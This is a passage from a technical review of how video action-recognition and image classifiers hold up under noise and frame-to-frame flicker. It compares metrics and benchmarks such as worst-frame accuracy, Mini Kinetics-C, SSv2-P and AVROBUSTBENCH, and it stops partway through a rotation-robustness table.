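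Let y_i be the true label of anchor a_i, and N_k(a_i) the approved neighbours within k frames of it. Let L be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Over N anchors,

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × [sum over i of the largest L(f(b), y_i) for any b in N_k(a_i)].

The study's measure, pm-k ("plus or minus k frames", with k = 10), scores each group of neighbouring frames by its largest loss. A wrong prediction on one neighbouring frame makes that loss 1, so the whole group counts as an error.

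Shankar and colleagues tested 47 image classifiers on two datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The table gives accuracy on the anchors, worst-frame accuracy, and the difference between them in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5 → 52.5 (−15.0) | 57.0 → 43.8 (−13.2) |
| ResNet-50, trained further on video frames | 80.8 → 65.7 (−15.1) | 91.4 → 82.0 (−9.4) |
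| ResNet-152, trained further on video frames | 84.8 → 70.2 (−14.6) | 92.9 → 84.7 (−8.2) |
| ResNet-50, trained further on the worst frame of each group | 36.2 → 29.8 (−6.4) | – |
| CLIP, without further training | 95.3 → 89.2 (−6.1) | 95.2 → 88.5 (−6.7) |

Every model lost accuracy. Accuracy on the worst frames rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the anchors, but higher accuracy alone didn't eliminate the loss.

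The drop from anchor accuracy to worst-frame accuracy can be misleading on its own. The ResNet-50 trained on worst frames dropped 6.4 points, close to CLIP's 6.1, but it classified only 36.2% of anchors correctly. Its worst-frame accuracy was 82% of its anchor accuracy, compared with 94% for CLIP and 78% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Worst-frame accuracy also depends on group size, since adding a frame can lower it but never raise it. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 99% of frames would get all 20 frames of a group right only 82% of the time. ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 67.5%, would get about 0.04% of groups fully right if its errors were independent, but it got 52.5%. Errors on neighbouring frames are therefore strongly correlated, contrary to the independence assumed in the simple calculation for frame voting.

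It is less clear how much of the flicker comes from noise. Large changes of scene are an unlikely cause, because the annotators' review reduced ResNet-152's drop only from 16.2 to 14.4 points on one dataset and from 10.0 to 8.9 on the other. Shankar and colleagues also tested models trained on a single synthetic corruption, such as Gaussian noise, shot noise or JPEG compression, and found median drops of 15.6 and 16.6 points. Either sensor noise and compression cause little of the flicker, or training on synthetic versions of them doesn't carry over to real video.

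Compression may contribute a little to the drop. When Shankar and colleagues left out the frames that the video file stores as changes from earlier frames, ResNet-152's drop shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points. But only 415 of the 1,109 anchors remained, and removing frames also makes the groups smaller, which makes the test easier. They concluded that compression wasn't a major cause.

The choice of measure greatly affects how serious the problem looks. In the preprint of the same study, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) note that Gu and colleagues had earlier found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers over the same 0.3 seconds. In the published version, Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier study's less strict measure. Both figures can be right, because a model may be correct on nearly every frame and still fail on at least one frame in many groups.

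The newest model in the study was CLIP, from 2021, and all 47 classifiers processed single images, so the results are mainly of historical interest for systems built on current encoders. Later work is also less favourable to CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models were less robust than standard ones on ImageNet-P, where a CLIP version of ResNet-50 had an average score of 113.69 (lower is steadier). The scores appear to be flip rates relative to AlexNet's. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested changed its label about half as often, with a score of 58.0.

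Model size probably explains part of the contrast. The CLIP score fell to 76.78 for a much larger ResNet, and Shankar and colleagues tested the largest CLIP model, a transformer. The labels also matter, because ImageNet-P counts a change from one dog breed to another as a flip, whereas the two video datasets use broader categories that label both breeds as dogs.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures features instead of labels. It tests two general-purpose image encoders, CLIP and DINO v2, partly with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is convenient for encoders because they have no fixed list of labels until someone trains a probe on them. It can't replace a flip rate, though, because a small change in the features can change the label when two classes have nearly equal scores.

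### Stability of graded outputs

A flip rate depends only on which score is highest, so it ignores how much the probabilities change. If the probabilities of "opening a door" and "cleaning a window" go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips although the output has barely changed. If they go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.55 and 0.45, the model's confidence falls sharply but the label stays the same.

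Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, define stability using a distance δ between outputs, so that the size of a change counts. For a video of τ frames, with f(x_t) now standing for the full output on frame t,

S = −E[ sum over t from 1 to τ − 1 of δ(f(x_t), f(x_{t+1})) ],

where E is the average over videos. The minus sign makes higher values mean steadier outputs, with 0 as the maximum. If δ is ordinary straight-line distance, the first change above adds about 0.03 to the sum and the second adds about 0.57.

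The consecutive flip rate is the special case in which δ is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they agree. The ten-frame example then has S = −4, and dividing by −9 gives the flip rate of 4/9. Because S is a sum, a longer video that flickers at the same rate scores worse, so scores should be compared only between videos of equal length or after averaging over pairs.

To cover corrupted video, Dutson and colleagues write ε_t for the corruption of frame t and y_t for the correct output. They define corruption stability as

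S_c = −E[ sum over t from 1 to τ − 1 of δ(f(ε_t(x_t)), f(ε_{t+1}(x_{t+1}))) ]

and corruption robustness as

R_c = −E[ sum over t from 1 to τ of δ(f(ε_t(x_t)), y_t) ].

S_c compares noisy outputs with each other, and R_c compares them with the truth. If the frames in the example are noisy, the example has an S_c of −4 and an R_c of −2. Predicting B for all ten frames would give an S_c of 0, which is perfect, and an R_c of −10, the worst possible.

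The formulas cover both noise drawn independently for each frame and noise shared across frames. When the scene is still and the noise is shared, an image model receives the same input at every frame. Its output can't change, so S_c is 0 whether the output is right or wrong. A good stability score may therefore only mean that the test used the same noise in every frame.

When the scene changes, a perfect model no longer scores 0. If someone opens a door and then closes it, a perfect frame-by-frame model changes its label once, so its S is −1 with the label distance. A model that repeats its first answer scores 0. Dutson and colleagues call this collapse, and their stabilising adapters collapsed when the training loss gave stability too much weight. Comparing S_c with S on the same videos helps separate flicker caused by noise from genuine changes, though noise heavy enough to freeze the label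 can make S_c better than S.

Distances between probabilities also depend on how confident a model tends to be. If all its probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its outputs can't change much, and it looks steadier than a more confident model that gives the same labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided probabilities because models differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. Dutson and colleagues tested their measures on denoising, image enhancement, depth estimation and the labelling of image regions. The formulas apply equally well to action labels, but those experiments include no results for them.

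### Models that label whole clips

A temporal model gives one output per clip, so the measured agreement depends on which clips the evaluator compares. In live use, a system might slide a window along the video and label frames 1 to 32, then 2 to 33, and so on. Successive clips then share 31 of their 32 frames, including the noise in them, and will usually agree for that reason alone.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the score of a clip is the average of N frame scores, each with independent noise of variance σ², and the window moves by s frames, where s is no more than N. The shared frames cancel when one average is subtracted from the next, so the difference has variance

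2sσ²/N².

Without overlap it would be 2σ²/N, which is N/s times larger. The noise in successive scores has a correlation of 1 − s/N.

On a difficult video, the choice between the right label and one rival may depend only on noise, so that each clip is right half the time. If the noise is normally distributed, two successive clips then disagree with probability arccos(1 − s/N)/π. For 32-frame clips at 30 frames per second, this gives the following figures.

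| Window moves by | Frames shared by successive clips | Accuracy | Flip rate | Label changes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 31 | 50% | 8% | 2.4 |
| 16 frames | 16 | 50% | 33% | 0.6 |
| 32 frames | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The model and its accuracy are the same in every row. Moving the window one frame at a time cuts the flip rate to a sixth of the rate for separate clips, but the label changes about five times as often per second because the system produces many more labels. A flip rate for clips therefore means little without the clip length, the gap between frames and the distance the window moves. Real temporal models do more than average frame scores, so these exact figures won't apply to them, but frames shared between windows should still make their outputs more alike.

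Clips from different parts of a video don't overlap, but they may show different things. Schiappa and colleagues collected the UCF101-DS dataset to test models under unusual conditions such as low light, rain or costumes. It contains 4,708 clips cut from 536 YouTube videos. MViT correctly labelled 32 of the 76 clips from one haircut video, and ResNet50 correctly labelled 18. For a high-jump video with 31 clips, MViT was right on 14, ResNet50 on 9, and X3D and R3D on 2.

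The haircut figures set a minimum for disagreement over all pairs of clips. Of the 2,850 possible pairs, 32 × 44 = 1,408 contain one right and one wrong label, so MViT's labels differed in at least 49% of pairs. The figures don't include the order of the right and wrong clips, so the consecutive flip rate can't be calculated from them. A vote over the whole video would still give "Haircut" if no single wrong label accounted for 32 or more of the 44 wrong answers.

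Schiappa and colleagues chose these two videos to show that clips from one video can give different results, so the videos aren't a typical sample. The paper doesn't state whether the clips overlap. It describes collecting only videos shorter than 60 seconds, so 76 separate clips would average less than 0.8 seconds each, which is very little time to recognise a haircut. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the clips show, and the example can't separate this from the effect of noise.

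To isolate the effect of noise, an evaluator needs clips with nearly the same content but different noise. Real footage can provide them if the clips skip frames. For example, a SlowFast clip with a gap of 2 might use frames 1, 3, 5, …, 63. Shifting it by one frame gives 2, 4, 6, …, 64, which shares no frames with the first clip but shows almost the same movement. If the camera's noise is independent from frame to frame, disagreement between the two clips comes from either noise or the model's sensitivity to a shift of a thirtieth of a second. The test is simpler with synthetic noise. The evaluator can add fresh noise to the same clip many times and compare each prediction with the prediction for the clean clip and with the true label. This extends ImageNet-P's noise test to video.

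## How much accuracy noise costs

Most tests of noise on action-recognition models report accuracy rather than agreement between predictions, and the losses in accuracy range from slight to nearly total. Schiappa and colleagues found that the transformer MViT keeps 95% of its clean accuracy under shot noise on Kinetics, while SlowFast keeps 8% under impulse noise on SSv2. A single figure for accuracy lost to noise therefore means little without the model, the dataset and the type of noise.

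### How the two main benchmarks work

Yi and colleagues built Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C in 2021. They picked 200 Kinetics classes and 87 SSv2 classes at random, trained models on clean videos from those classes, and tested them on 60 corrupted copies of each validation video, covering 12 kinds of corruption at five severities. Of the 12, only shot noise is pure noise. Yi and colleagues used less noise and blur than earlier image benchmarks, and more weather and transmission faults, to better match the mix of problems that occurs in nature.

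Let CA_{c,s} be a model's accuracy under corruption c at severity s. The benchmark computes

PC_c = (1/5) × [CA_{c,1} + … + CA_{c,5}],

then averages PC_c over the 12 corruptions to get mPC, the mean performance under corruption. Dividing mPC by the accuracy on clean video gives rPC, which is relative robustness averaged over all the corruptions.

The benchmark ranks models by mPC, in which shot noise counts for only a twelfth. On Mini Kinetics-C, SlowFast ranks above the smaller 3D ResNet-18, with an mPC of 54.3% against 53.3%, but under shot noise alone it scores 33.4% against 47.7%. Even if SlowFast had lost no accuracy to shot noise, its mPC would have been only 3 points higher. The shot-noise column is therefore a better guide than the ranking for choosing a model to use in a dark warehouse.

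The "-P" sets of Schiappa and colleagues cover noise more fully. They contain every test video from HMDB51, UCF101, Kinetics-400 and SSv2 under 18 kinds of perturbation, each at five severities. SSv2-P alone contains 2,229,930 videos. Four of the perturbations are noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle). The others are three kinds of blur, three of compression, three of camera motion and five changes to the order or timing of frames.

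Each model gets two scores. If A_c is its accuracy on clean video and A_{p,s} its accuracy under perturbation p at severity s, both in per cent, then

absolute robustness = 1 − (A_c − A_{p,s}) / 100,

relative robustness = 1 − (A_c − A_{p,s}) / A_c = A_{p,s} / A_c.

A network can score lower on both absolute and relative robustness and still be more accurate on noisy video. Under Gaussian noise on HMDB51, the 3D ResNet (R3D) trained from scratch has an absolute robustness of 0.84 and a relative robustness of 0.38, while the same network pretrained on Kinetics has 0.63 and 0.36. The pretrained network scores lower because it had more accuracy to lose, but it is right about twice as often under noise. Together, the two scores determine the underlying accuracies, which fall from about 26% to about 10% for the network trained from scratch and from about 58% to about 21% for the pretrained one.

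The most likely reading is that both benchmarks add independent noise to each frame, but this is an assumption. Code that adds noise to images usually draws new random numbers each time it runs, so a program that processes frames one by one would normally give each frame fresh noise. Yi and colleagues class shot noise as spatial, but spatial noise could still repeat the same random pattern throughout a clip. Schiappa and colleagues don't specify how they draw the noise, and their project page, *A Large-Scale Analysis on Robustness in Action Recognition* (2023), doesn't settle the question.

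Schiappa and colleagues also saved the perturbed videos before testing models on them. If they used a compressed video format, the compression would have smoothed the noise and made it more similar between neighbouring frames.

### The losses under noise

The table gives the accuracies that Yi and colleagues reported on clean video and under shot noise (averaged over the five severities), and the share of its clean accuracy that each model keeps under noise. S3D is a version of I3D that replaces many of its 3D convolutions with 2D ones, which need less computation.

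| Model | Mini Kinetics, clean → shot noise | Share kept | Mini SSV2, clean → shot noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4 → 50.8 | 73% | 58.2 → 40.3 | 69% |
| I3D | 70.5 → 56.1 | 80% | 58.5 → 43.7 | 75% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 → 47.7 | 72% | 53.0 → 34.1 | 64% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 → 49.6 | 68% | 57.4 → 39.8 | 69% |
| SlowFast | 69.2 → 33.4 | 48% | 48.7 → 26.9 | 55% |
| X3D | 62.6 → 33.2 | 53% | 49.9 → 32.9 | 66% |
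| TAM | 66.9 → 47.6 | 71% | 61.8 → 39.1 | 63% |
| TimeSformer | 82.2 → 74.7 | 91% | 60.5 → 41.9 | 69% |

Shot noise lowers the accuracy of these eight models by an average of about 21 points on Mini Kinetics and 19 on Mini SSV2. TimeSformer keeps much more of its accuracy than the others on Mini Kinetics, but on Mini SSV2, where motion matters more, it keeps no more than S3D or 3D ResNet-50.

Schiappa and colleagues' results separate the four types of noise. The figures below are relative robustness, again averaged over five severities.

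| Dataset and noise | R3D | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400P, Gaussian | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Kinetics-400P, impulse | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Kinetics-400P, shot | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Kinetics-400P, speckle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| SSv2-P, Gaussian | – | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.46 | – |
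| SSv2-P, impulse | – | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| SSv2-P, shot | – | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.75 | – |
| SSv2-P, speckle | – | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.70 | – |

The relative robustness of 0.72 for SlowFast under shot noise on Kinetics is a correction. The paper prints 0.82, but it also gives an absolute robustness of 0.79, and relative robustness can't exceed absolute robustness when noise lowers accuracy. The value 0.72 fits both the absolute score and the paper's average of 0.53 for SlowFast over the four types of noise.

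SlowFast's two scores on SSv2 imply a clean accuracy of about 62%. Gaussian noise therefore reduces it to roughly 7% and impulse noise to roughly 5%. Random guessing among 174 equally common labels would be right 0.6% of the time, so the model extracts some information from the noisy videos, but very little.

Gaussian and impulse noise seem far more harmful than shot and speckle noise in the table, but the table can't establish this because severity 3 of one type doesn't necessarily disturb the pixels as much as severity 3 of another. The paper's main text also says that shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, while the supplement says that higher severities replace a larger proportion of the pixels, which is how impulse noise works. Comparing models under the same noise is safer than comparing types of noise.

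Schiappa and colleagues took ten clips from each Kinetics video, whereas Yi and colleagues took one. If Schiappa and colleagues averaged the ten clips' scores, as is usual, some random error should have cancelled. SlowFast still lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. A loss that remains after such averaging is consistent with the ReLU shift calculated earlier. The study doesn't include a one-clip result on the same videos, which would show how much the averaging helped.

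### The same model can look strong or weak

An architecture's robustness to noise can change from one dataset to another. X3D is the most robust of the four models on SSv2-P under all four types of noise, with a relative robustness of 0.57 under Gaussian noise. But on UCF101 and HMDB51, after pretraining on Kinetics, it is the least robust of six models, at 0.18 and 0.21. MViT remains robust on both, at 0.79 and 0.83. TimeSformer falls from 0.75 on Kinetics to 0.61 on UCF101 and 0.50 on HMDB51.

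Pretraining on Kinetics raised relative robustness to Gaussian noise on UCF101 for R3D (from 0.28 to 0.41), I3D (0.39 to 0.50), SlowFast (0.33 to 0.38) and MViT (0.68 to 0.79), but lowered it for X3D (0.30 to 0.18). The drop for X3D is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, since a problem in a single training run could have caused it.

Shot noise is the only type of noise that the two benchmarks share, so it allows a direct comparison. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps.

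| Model | Kinetics: Yi and colleagues | Kinetics: Schiappa and colleagues | SSv2: Yi and colleagues | SSv2: Schiappa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 80% | 79% | 75% | 53% |
| SlowFast | 48% | 72% | 55% | 38% |
| X3D | 53% | 79% | 66% | 81% |
| TimeSformer | 91% | 94% | 69% | 75% |

The two benchmarks give similar results for I3D and TimeSformer on Kinetics, but differ by about 25 points on SlowFast and X3D. On SSv2, Yi and colleagues found I3D and SlowFast much more robust than Schiappa and colleagues did, and X3D less robust. Both studies appear to have scored one clip per video on SSv2, so the number of clips probably doesn't explain these differences. The studies also differ in their trained weights, number of classes, frame sampling and noise strength, any of which could be responsible. The firmest finding about a single model in the two benchmarks is that SlowFast comes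 last in every column. To find out how many points a particular system will lose, an engineer would need to test it with its own frame sampling and its own camera's noise.

### Noise compared with other corruptions

Noise is among the most damaging corruptions in both benchmarks, though not always the worst. The next table shows the average accuracy loss across Yi and colleagues' eight models, in percentage points. Both kinds of compression use the H.265 video format, one with a fixed quality setting and the other with a target bit rate.

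| Corruption | Mini Kinetics-C | Mini SSV2-C |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Fog | 26.0 | 16.2 |
| Contrast | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| Rain | 18.8 | 25.2 |
| Motion blur | 14.8 | 21.2 |
| Compression, fixed quality | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Compression, target bit rate | 6.7 | 4.9 |

Shot noise causes the third-largest loss of accuracy on both datasets. Fog and contrast changes, which hide appearance, reduce accuracy more on Mini Kinetics, while rain and motion blur do so on Mini SSV2. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain damages temporal information more than a contrast change does. They also describe rain and shot noise as similar in kind, but models differ in which of the two hurts them more. On Mini SSV2, TAM keeps 31% of its accuracy in rain and 63% under shot noise, whereas SlowFast keeps 70% in rain and 55% under shot noise. A good result in synthetic rain is therefore little evidence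 of how a model will cope with a grainy sensor.

In Schiappa and colleagues' Kinetics results, noise is the most damaging of the five perturbation categories for all four convolutional models. Their relative robustness averages 0.53 to 0.62 under noise and 0.70 to 0.75 under blur. Blur hurts the two transformers more than noise does. TimeSformer averages 0.79 under blur and 0.84 under noise, and MViT averages 0.82 and 0.91. On SSv2, noise is the worst category for I3D, SlowFast and TimeSformer, but X3D loses slightly more when the order or timing of the frames changes. These averages depend on the strength chosen for each perturbation, so they may not carry over to real-world video.

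### How failing models pile their predictions onto a few classes

Under heavy noise, wrong answers concentrate on a few labels. Schiappa and colleagues show this with confusion matrices, which have a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label. An accurate model's predictions fall mostly on the diagonal. On SSv2 at severity 4, the matrices for both SlowFast and TimeSformer instead have dark vertical bars under shot, impulse and speckle noise, because the models give the same few labels to videos from nearly every class. SlowFast's strongest bar is at the label "Showing something next to something".

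The label that the model wrongly favours depends on the type of corruption. When Schiappa and colleagues disturbed the order or timing of the frames instead of adding noise, SlowFast's errors were mostly "Hitting something with something", followed by "Stacking number of something". They suggest that in shuffled frames one object can seem to hit another at random moments, but they offer no similar explanation for noise. The label favoured under noise, "Showing something next to something", describes an arrangement with little movement. Perhaps noise hides the real motion and the model defaults to a nearly still class, rather than mistaking flicker for an action. The confusion matrices don't show whether the cause is a loss of motion information or a general drift of the features towards one class.

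The features break down in the same way. Schiappa and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, where clean videos of the same action form clusters. Under speckle and impulse noise, these clusters merge as severity rises for SlowFast, X3D and TimeSformer. Once the features of most videos overlap, a small bias in the final layer can give them all the same label.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model is giving most noisy videos the same label. Suppose a model gives one label to 90% of all videos regardless of content, and the test set has 174 equally common classes. Those predictions are right once in 174 times, so even if the model labels the remaining 10% of videos perfectly, its accuracy is only about 10.5%. But it correctly identifies at least 90% of the videos in the favoured class. If that is a higher share than on clean video, noise will appear to help with that action in a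 table of accuracy by class. An evaluator can detect the problem without the true labels by counting how often the model predicts each label on noisy and on clean video.

### Newer encoders on kitchen video

In 2026, Alrasheed and colleagues compared three generations of V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism on EGTEA Gaze+, a dataset of kitchen activities filmed from the cook's point of view. All five encoders have about 300 million parameters. They froze the encoders, trained the same small probe on top of each, and tested it on 1,653 clips from 106 action classes, such as opening a fridge. They applied six corruptions, which were motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise, brightness and elastic transform, which bends the image. Each was applied at three severities.

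The published EGTEA figures combine the corruptions, but they let us bound the accuracy lost to impulse noise. Let r be the average share of accuracy kept over the five corruptions other than elastic transform. If none of the other four raises accuracy above its clean level, their shares add up to at most 4, so the share kept under impulse noise is at least 5r − 4. The last column gives this minimum.

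| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Share kept, all six | Share kept, without elastic transform | Minimum share kept under impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 0.872 | 0.972 | 0.86 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 0.857 | 0.939 | 0.70 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.66 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 0.810 | 0.902 | 0.51 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 0.663 | 0.704 | none |

V-JEPA 2.1 loses at most about 14% of its accuracy to impulse noise, averaged over three severities. In Schiappa and colleagues' 2023 tests, the convolutional models lost more than half of their accuracy on Kinetics to impulse noise. The datasets and severities differ, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress exactly, but it does show that the older losses are a poor guide to current encoders.

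The results were similar on SSv2, where Alrasheed and colleagues tested 500 videos. V-JEPA 2.1 kept the largest share of its accuracy under five of the six corruptions, with some of its largest leads under impulse noise, snow and brightness. They attribute this to the training objective. Two videos that differ only in pixel statistics can have almost the same target features, so V-JEPA's training does not reward preserving the difference, whereas VideoMAEv2's pixel targets reward representing fine texture.

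That explanation is plausible but not proven. The encoders also differ in input resolution, clip length and training data, and Alrasheed and colleagues present their results as consistent with an effect of the objective, not as a measure of it. With elastic transform excluded, the encoders rank in the same order by share of accuracy kept as by clean accuracy, so better features in general might explain both. VideoPrism's low clean accuracy also makes it a weak point of comparison, since a probe that works poorly with an encoder's features on clean video may fail on noisy video for the same reason.

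The cosine similarity between a model's clean and corrupted features can't replace measuring its accuracy. VideoPrism has the highest average similarity of the five models, at 0.994 compared with 0.944 for V-JEPA 2.1, yet it loses the largest share of its accuracy.

Alrasheed and colleagues separately compared the frozen V-JEPA 2 on SSv2 with VideoMAE and TimeSformer, two networks trained directly on that dataset. TimeSformer's accuracy fell most steeply as the corruptions grew, although it was the most robust model in Yi and colleagues' overall scores. These results again pool noise with other corruptions, so noise may not be the main cause of the drop.

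### Noise in sound and picture together

Many recent systems also use sound. Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, corrupted the sound and picture of the same video simultaneously, with 15 corruptions at five severities. Four of the 15 are Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise. They applied Hendrycks and Dietterich's image code to every frame and added noise of the same name to the sound. At severity 5, the added noise is as powerful as the original sound.

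The table gives accuracy at severity 5 on Kinetics-2C, the corrupted version of a 32-class set of Kinetics videos with sound. CAV-MAE, UAVM and Wav2CLIP are recognition networks that combine sound and picture. VideoLLaMA-2 is a language model that answers questions about videos.

| Model | Visual input | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | one frame | 88.1 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 |
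| UAVM | full video | 78.1 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 37.9 |
| Wav2CLIP | full video | 52.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| VideoLLaMA-2 | video | 76.4 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 42.9 |

Wav2CLIP's accuracy drops almost to the 3.1% expected from random guessing, except under speckle noise. VideoLLaMA-2 keeps 28% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. It answers in free text, and Maharana and colleagues use another network to match each answer to the closest class name, so some of the loss may come from reasonable but oddly worded answers. VideoLLaMA-2 dates from 2024, so its results don't show how the video-language models of 2026 behave.

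These losses are hard to compare with those in the video-only benchmarks because they were measured at the highest severity rather than averaged over five, and part of the damage is in the sound. Maharana and colleagues measured the effects of corrupting picture and sound separately for CAV-MAE, though only as an average over all 15 corruptions. On Kinetics-2C, corrupting the picture alone lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, corrupting the sound alone lowered it by 7.1, and corrupting both lowered it by 30.0, about 10 points more than the sum. On VGGSound-2C, which has 309 classes of everyday events with distinctive sounds, the losses were 9.5, 15.0 and 29.9 points. Evidently, a clean soundtrack can make up for much of the damage to the picture, and a clean picture for much of the damage to the sound, but neither can help when the same fault affects both. Low light degrades the picture but not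 the sound, so the losses from corrupting both probably overstate how much accuracy such a system would lose in a dark room.

The benchmark's kitchen videos test motion and appearance more directly, because models have to name a verb and a noun for each action. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, TBN, a network that combines pictures and sound over short windows, falls from 66.0% to 54.5% on verbs and from 47.3% to 23.3% on nouns. TIM, a transformer that uses a longer stretch of video, falls from 77.1% to 65.1% on verbs and from 67.3% to 42.6% on nouns. Both models lose about twice as many points on nouns as on verbs, which counts against the claim that noise always hurts the perception of motion most. However, the verb scores don't show how well the models still perceive motion. A few common verbs, such as taking and putting, cover much of what people do in a kitchen, and sounds such as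 running water help to identify others.

### How people compare

Maharana and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to pick the best label for each of 30 difficult videos from VGGSound-2C at severity 5. The volunteers were right about 89% of the time and took 20 to 30 seconds per video. They found the digital corruptions, which include the four types of noise, slightly harder than the rest.

CAV-MAE scores between 20% and 25% on the same dataset under the four types of noise, more than 60 points below the volunteers' 89%, but this gap exaggerates the human advantage. The volunteers chose from 20 labels and the model from 309, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time for the volunteers and 0.3% for the model. The volunteers also saw and heard the whole video, while CAV-MAE saw one frame. Their 30 videos came from all 15 corruptions, not just noise. A fairer test would give a model that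 reads the full video the same 30 clips and 20 labels, and would also test both people and model on the clean versions. Even so, the volunteers' accuracy shows that most of these videos still contain enough information to identify the event, at a severity where the models fail on most of the noisy ones.

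## Whether temporal models are more robust than image models

Every model in the main comparisons of Yi and colleagues and of Schiappa and colleagues combines frames inside the network, so neither benchmark shows how an image model would do on the same noisy videos. The closest evidence doesn't consistently favour either kind of model, but it suggests that a disturbance that changes from frame to frame can severely reduce accuracy when the label depends on motion.

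### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare an image model and a temporal model that differ only in how they combine information across frames. Both would start from the same backbone and pretrained weights, train on the same labelled videos, and receive the same frames with the same noise. The usual image baseline is Temporal Segment Networks (TSN), which averages an image network's scores over frames from different parts of a video. The temporal model would add temporal filters or attention to the same network.

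Huang and colleagues gave one frozen encoder eight frames of clean video, first separately and then together. Adding noise to the frames would turn this comparison into a robustness test, although an encoder trained on whole clips may handle single frames badly for reasons unrelated to noise.

The test should report accuracy as well as relative robustness, because an image model may have little accuracy to lose on a motion task. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes an extreme case, the Appearance Free Dataset, a synthetic version of UCF101 in which the action can be recognized only from movement across frames. An image model that averages its scores across frames would be near chance on this dataset with or without noise, so its relative robustness would be close to a perfect 1.

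Comparing each model with itself, under noise that is either shared across frames or independent in each frame but equally strong, avoids much of the matching problem. Independent noise should be slightly easier than shared noise for an image model that averages its scores across frames, and harder for a temporal model that relies on frame differences. A difference in backbone or pretraining would not easily produce these opposite effects. Ge and colleagues' test with redrawn distortions measured only features, not accuracy, and the closest published accuracy results use rotation.

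### A 2D network with a temporal module

In the main table of Yi and colleagues, TAM is the model closest to an image model. They describe it as the only one with a "pure 2D CNN", a convolutional network with ordinary image filters, but its temporal module places it between image and temporal models. On both datasets, TAM keeps the smallest share of its clean-video accuracy over all 12 corruptions.

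The closest match to TAM in the table is 3D ResNet-50, which has the same backbone depth and takes the same number of input frames. The figures below are shares of clean accuracy, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Corruption | TAM, Mini Kinetics | 3D ResNet-50, Mini Kinetics | TAM, Mini SSV2 | 3D ResNet-50, Mini SSV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 76% | 81% | 74% | 81% |
| Shot noise | 71% | 68% | 63% | 69% |
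| Rain | 71% | 65% | 31% | 43% |
| Fog | 54% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Contrast | 57% | 71% | 84% | 83% |
| Saturation | 68% | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Motion blur | 67% | 81% | 54% | 63% |

On Mini Kinetics, TAM's poor overall score comes mainly from fog, contrast, saturation and motion blur. It does slightly better than 3D ResNet-50 under shot noise and rain, the two corruptions in the table most likely to add flicker. On Mini SSV2 it does worse than 3D ResNet-50 under both, so the results don't consistently support the idea that fewer temporal filters mean less harm from flicker. The gaps under shot noise are three and six points, and a second training run might change them.

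Temporal models also differ a great deal from one another, so whether an image model is more robust can depend on which temporal model it is compared with. Under shot noise on Mini Kinetics, TAM and 3D ResNet-50 keep more than 60% of their accuracy, while SlowFast and X3D, which also use ResNet-50 backbones, keep less.

A few comparisons include models that process frames singly, but their results conflict. In Maharana and colleagues' tests with sound, CAV-MAE received one frame and kept 58% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise, while UAVM received the full video and kept 48%. *RO-Bench* (2025) tested video-language models on videos with edited objects, backgrounds or styles. Models that used the frozen image encoder CLIP did worse than models with larger or fine-tuned video encoders. The edits also reduced accuracy about twice as much on action recognition as on questions about whether an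 object was present (24.0% against 11.5%). Neither result isolates the effect of combining frames. The audio-visual models differed in design and also received noisy sound. The encoders in *RO-Bench* differed in size and training, and an edited background is a very different problem from grain.

### Constant and random rotation

Schiappa and colleagues rotated videos in two ways. Constant rotation turns every frame by the same angle, as if the camera were mounted crookedly, while random rotation uses a newly drawn angle for each frame. The two resemble shared and independent noise, except that rotation moves the whole picture. The table gives relative robustness under constant and then random rotation, averaged over five severities. The models in the HMDB51 column were pretrained on Kinetics.

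| Model | Kinetics-400P | HMDB51-P | SSv2-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.59 → 0.88 | – |
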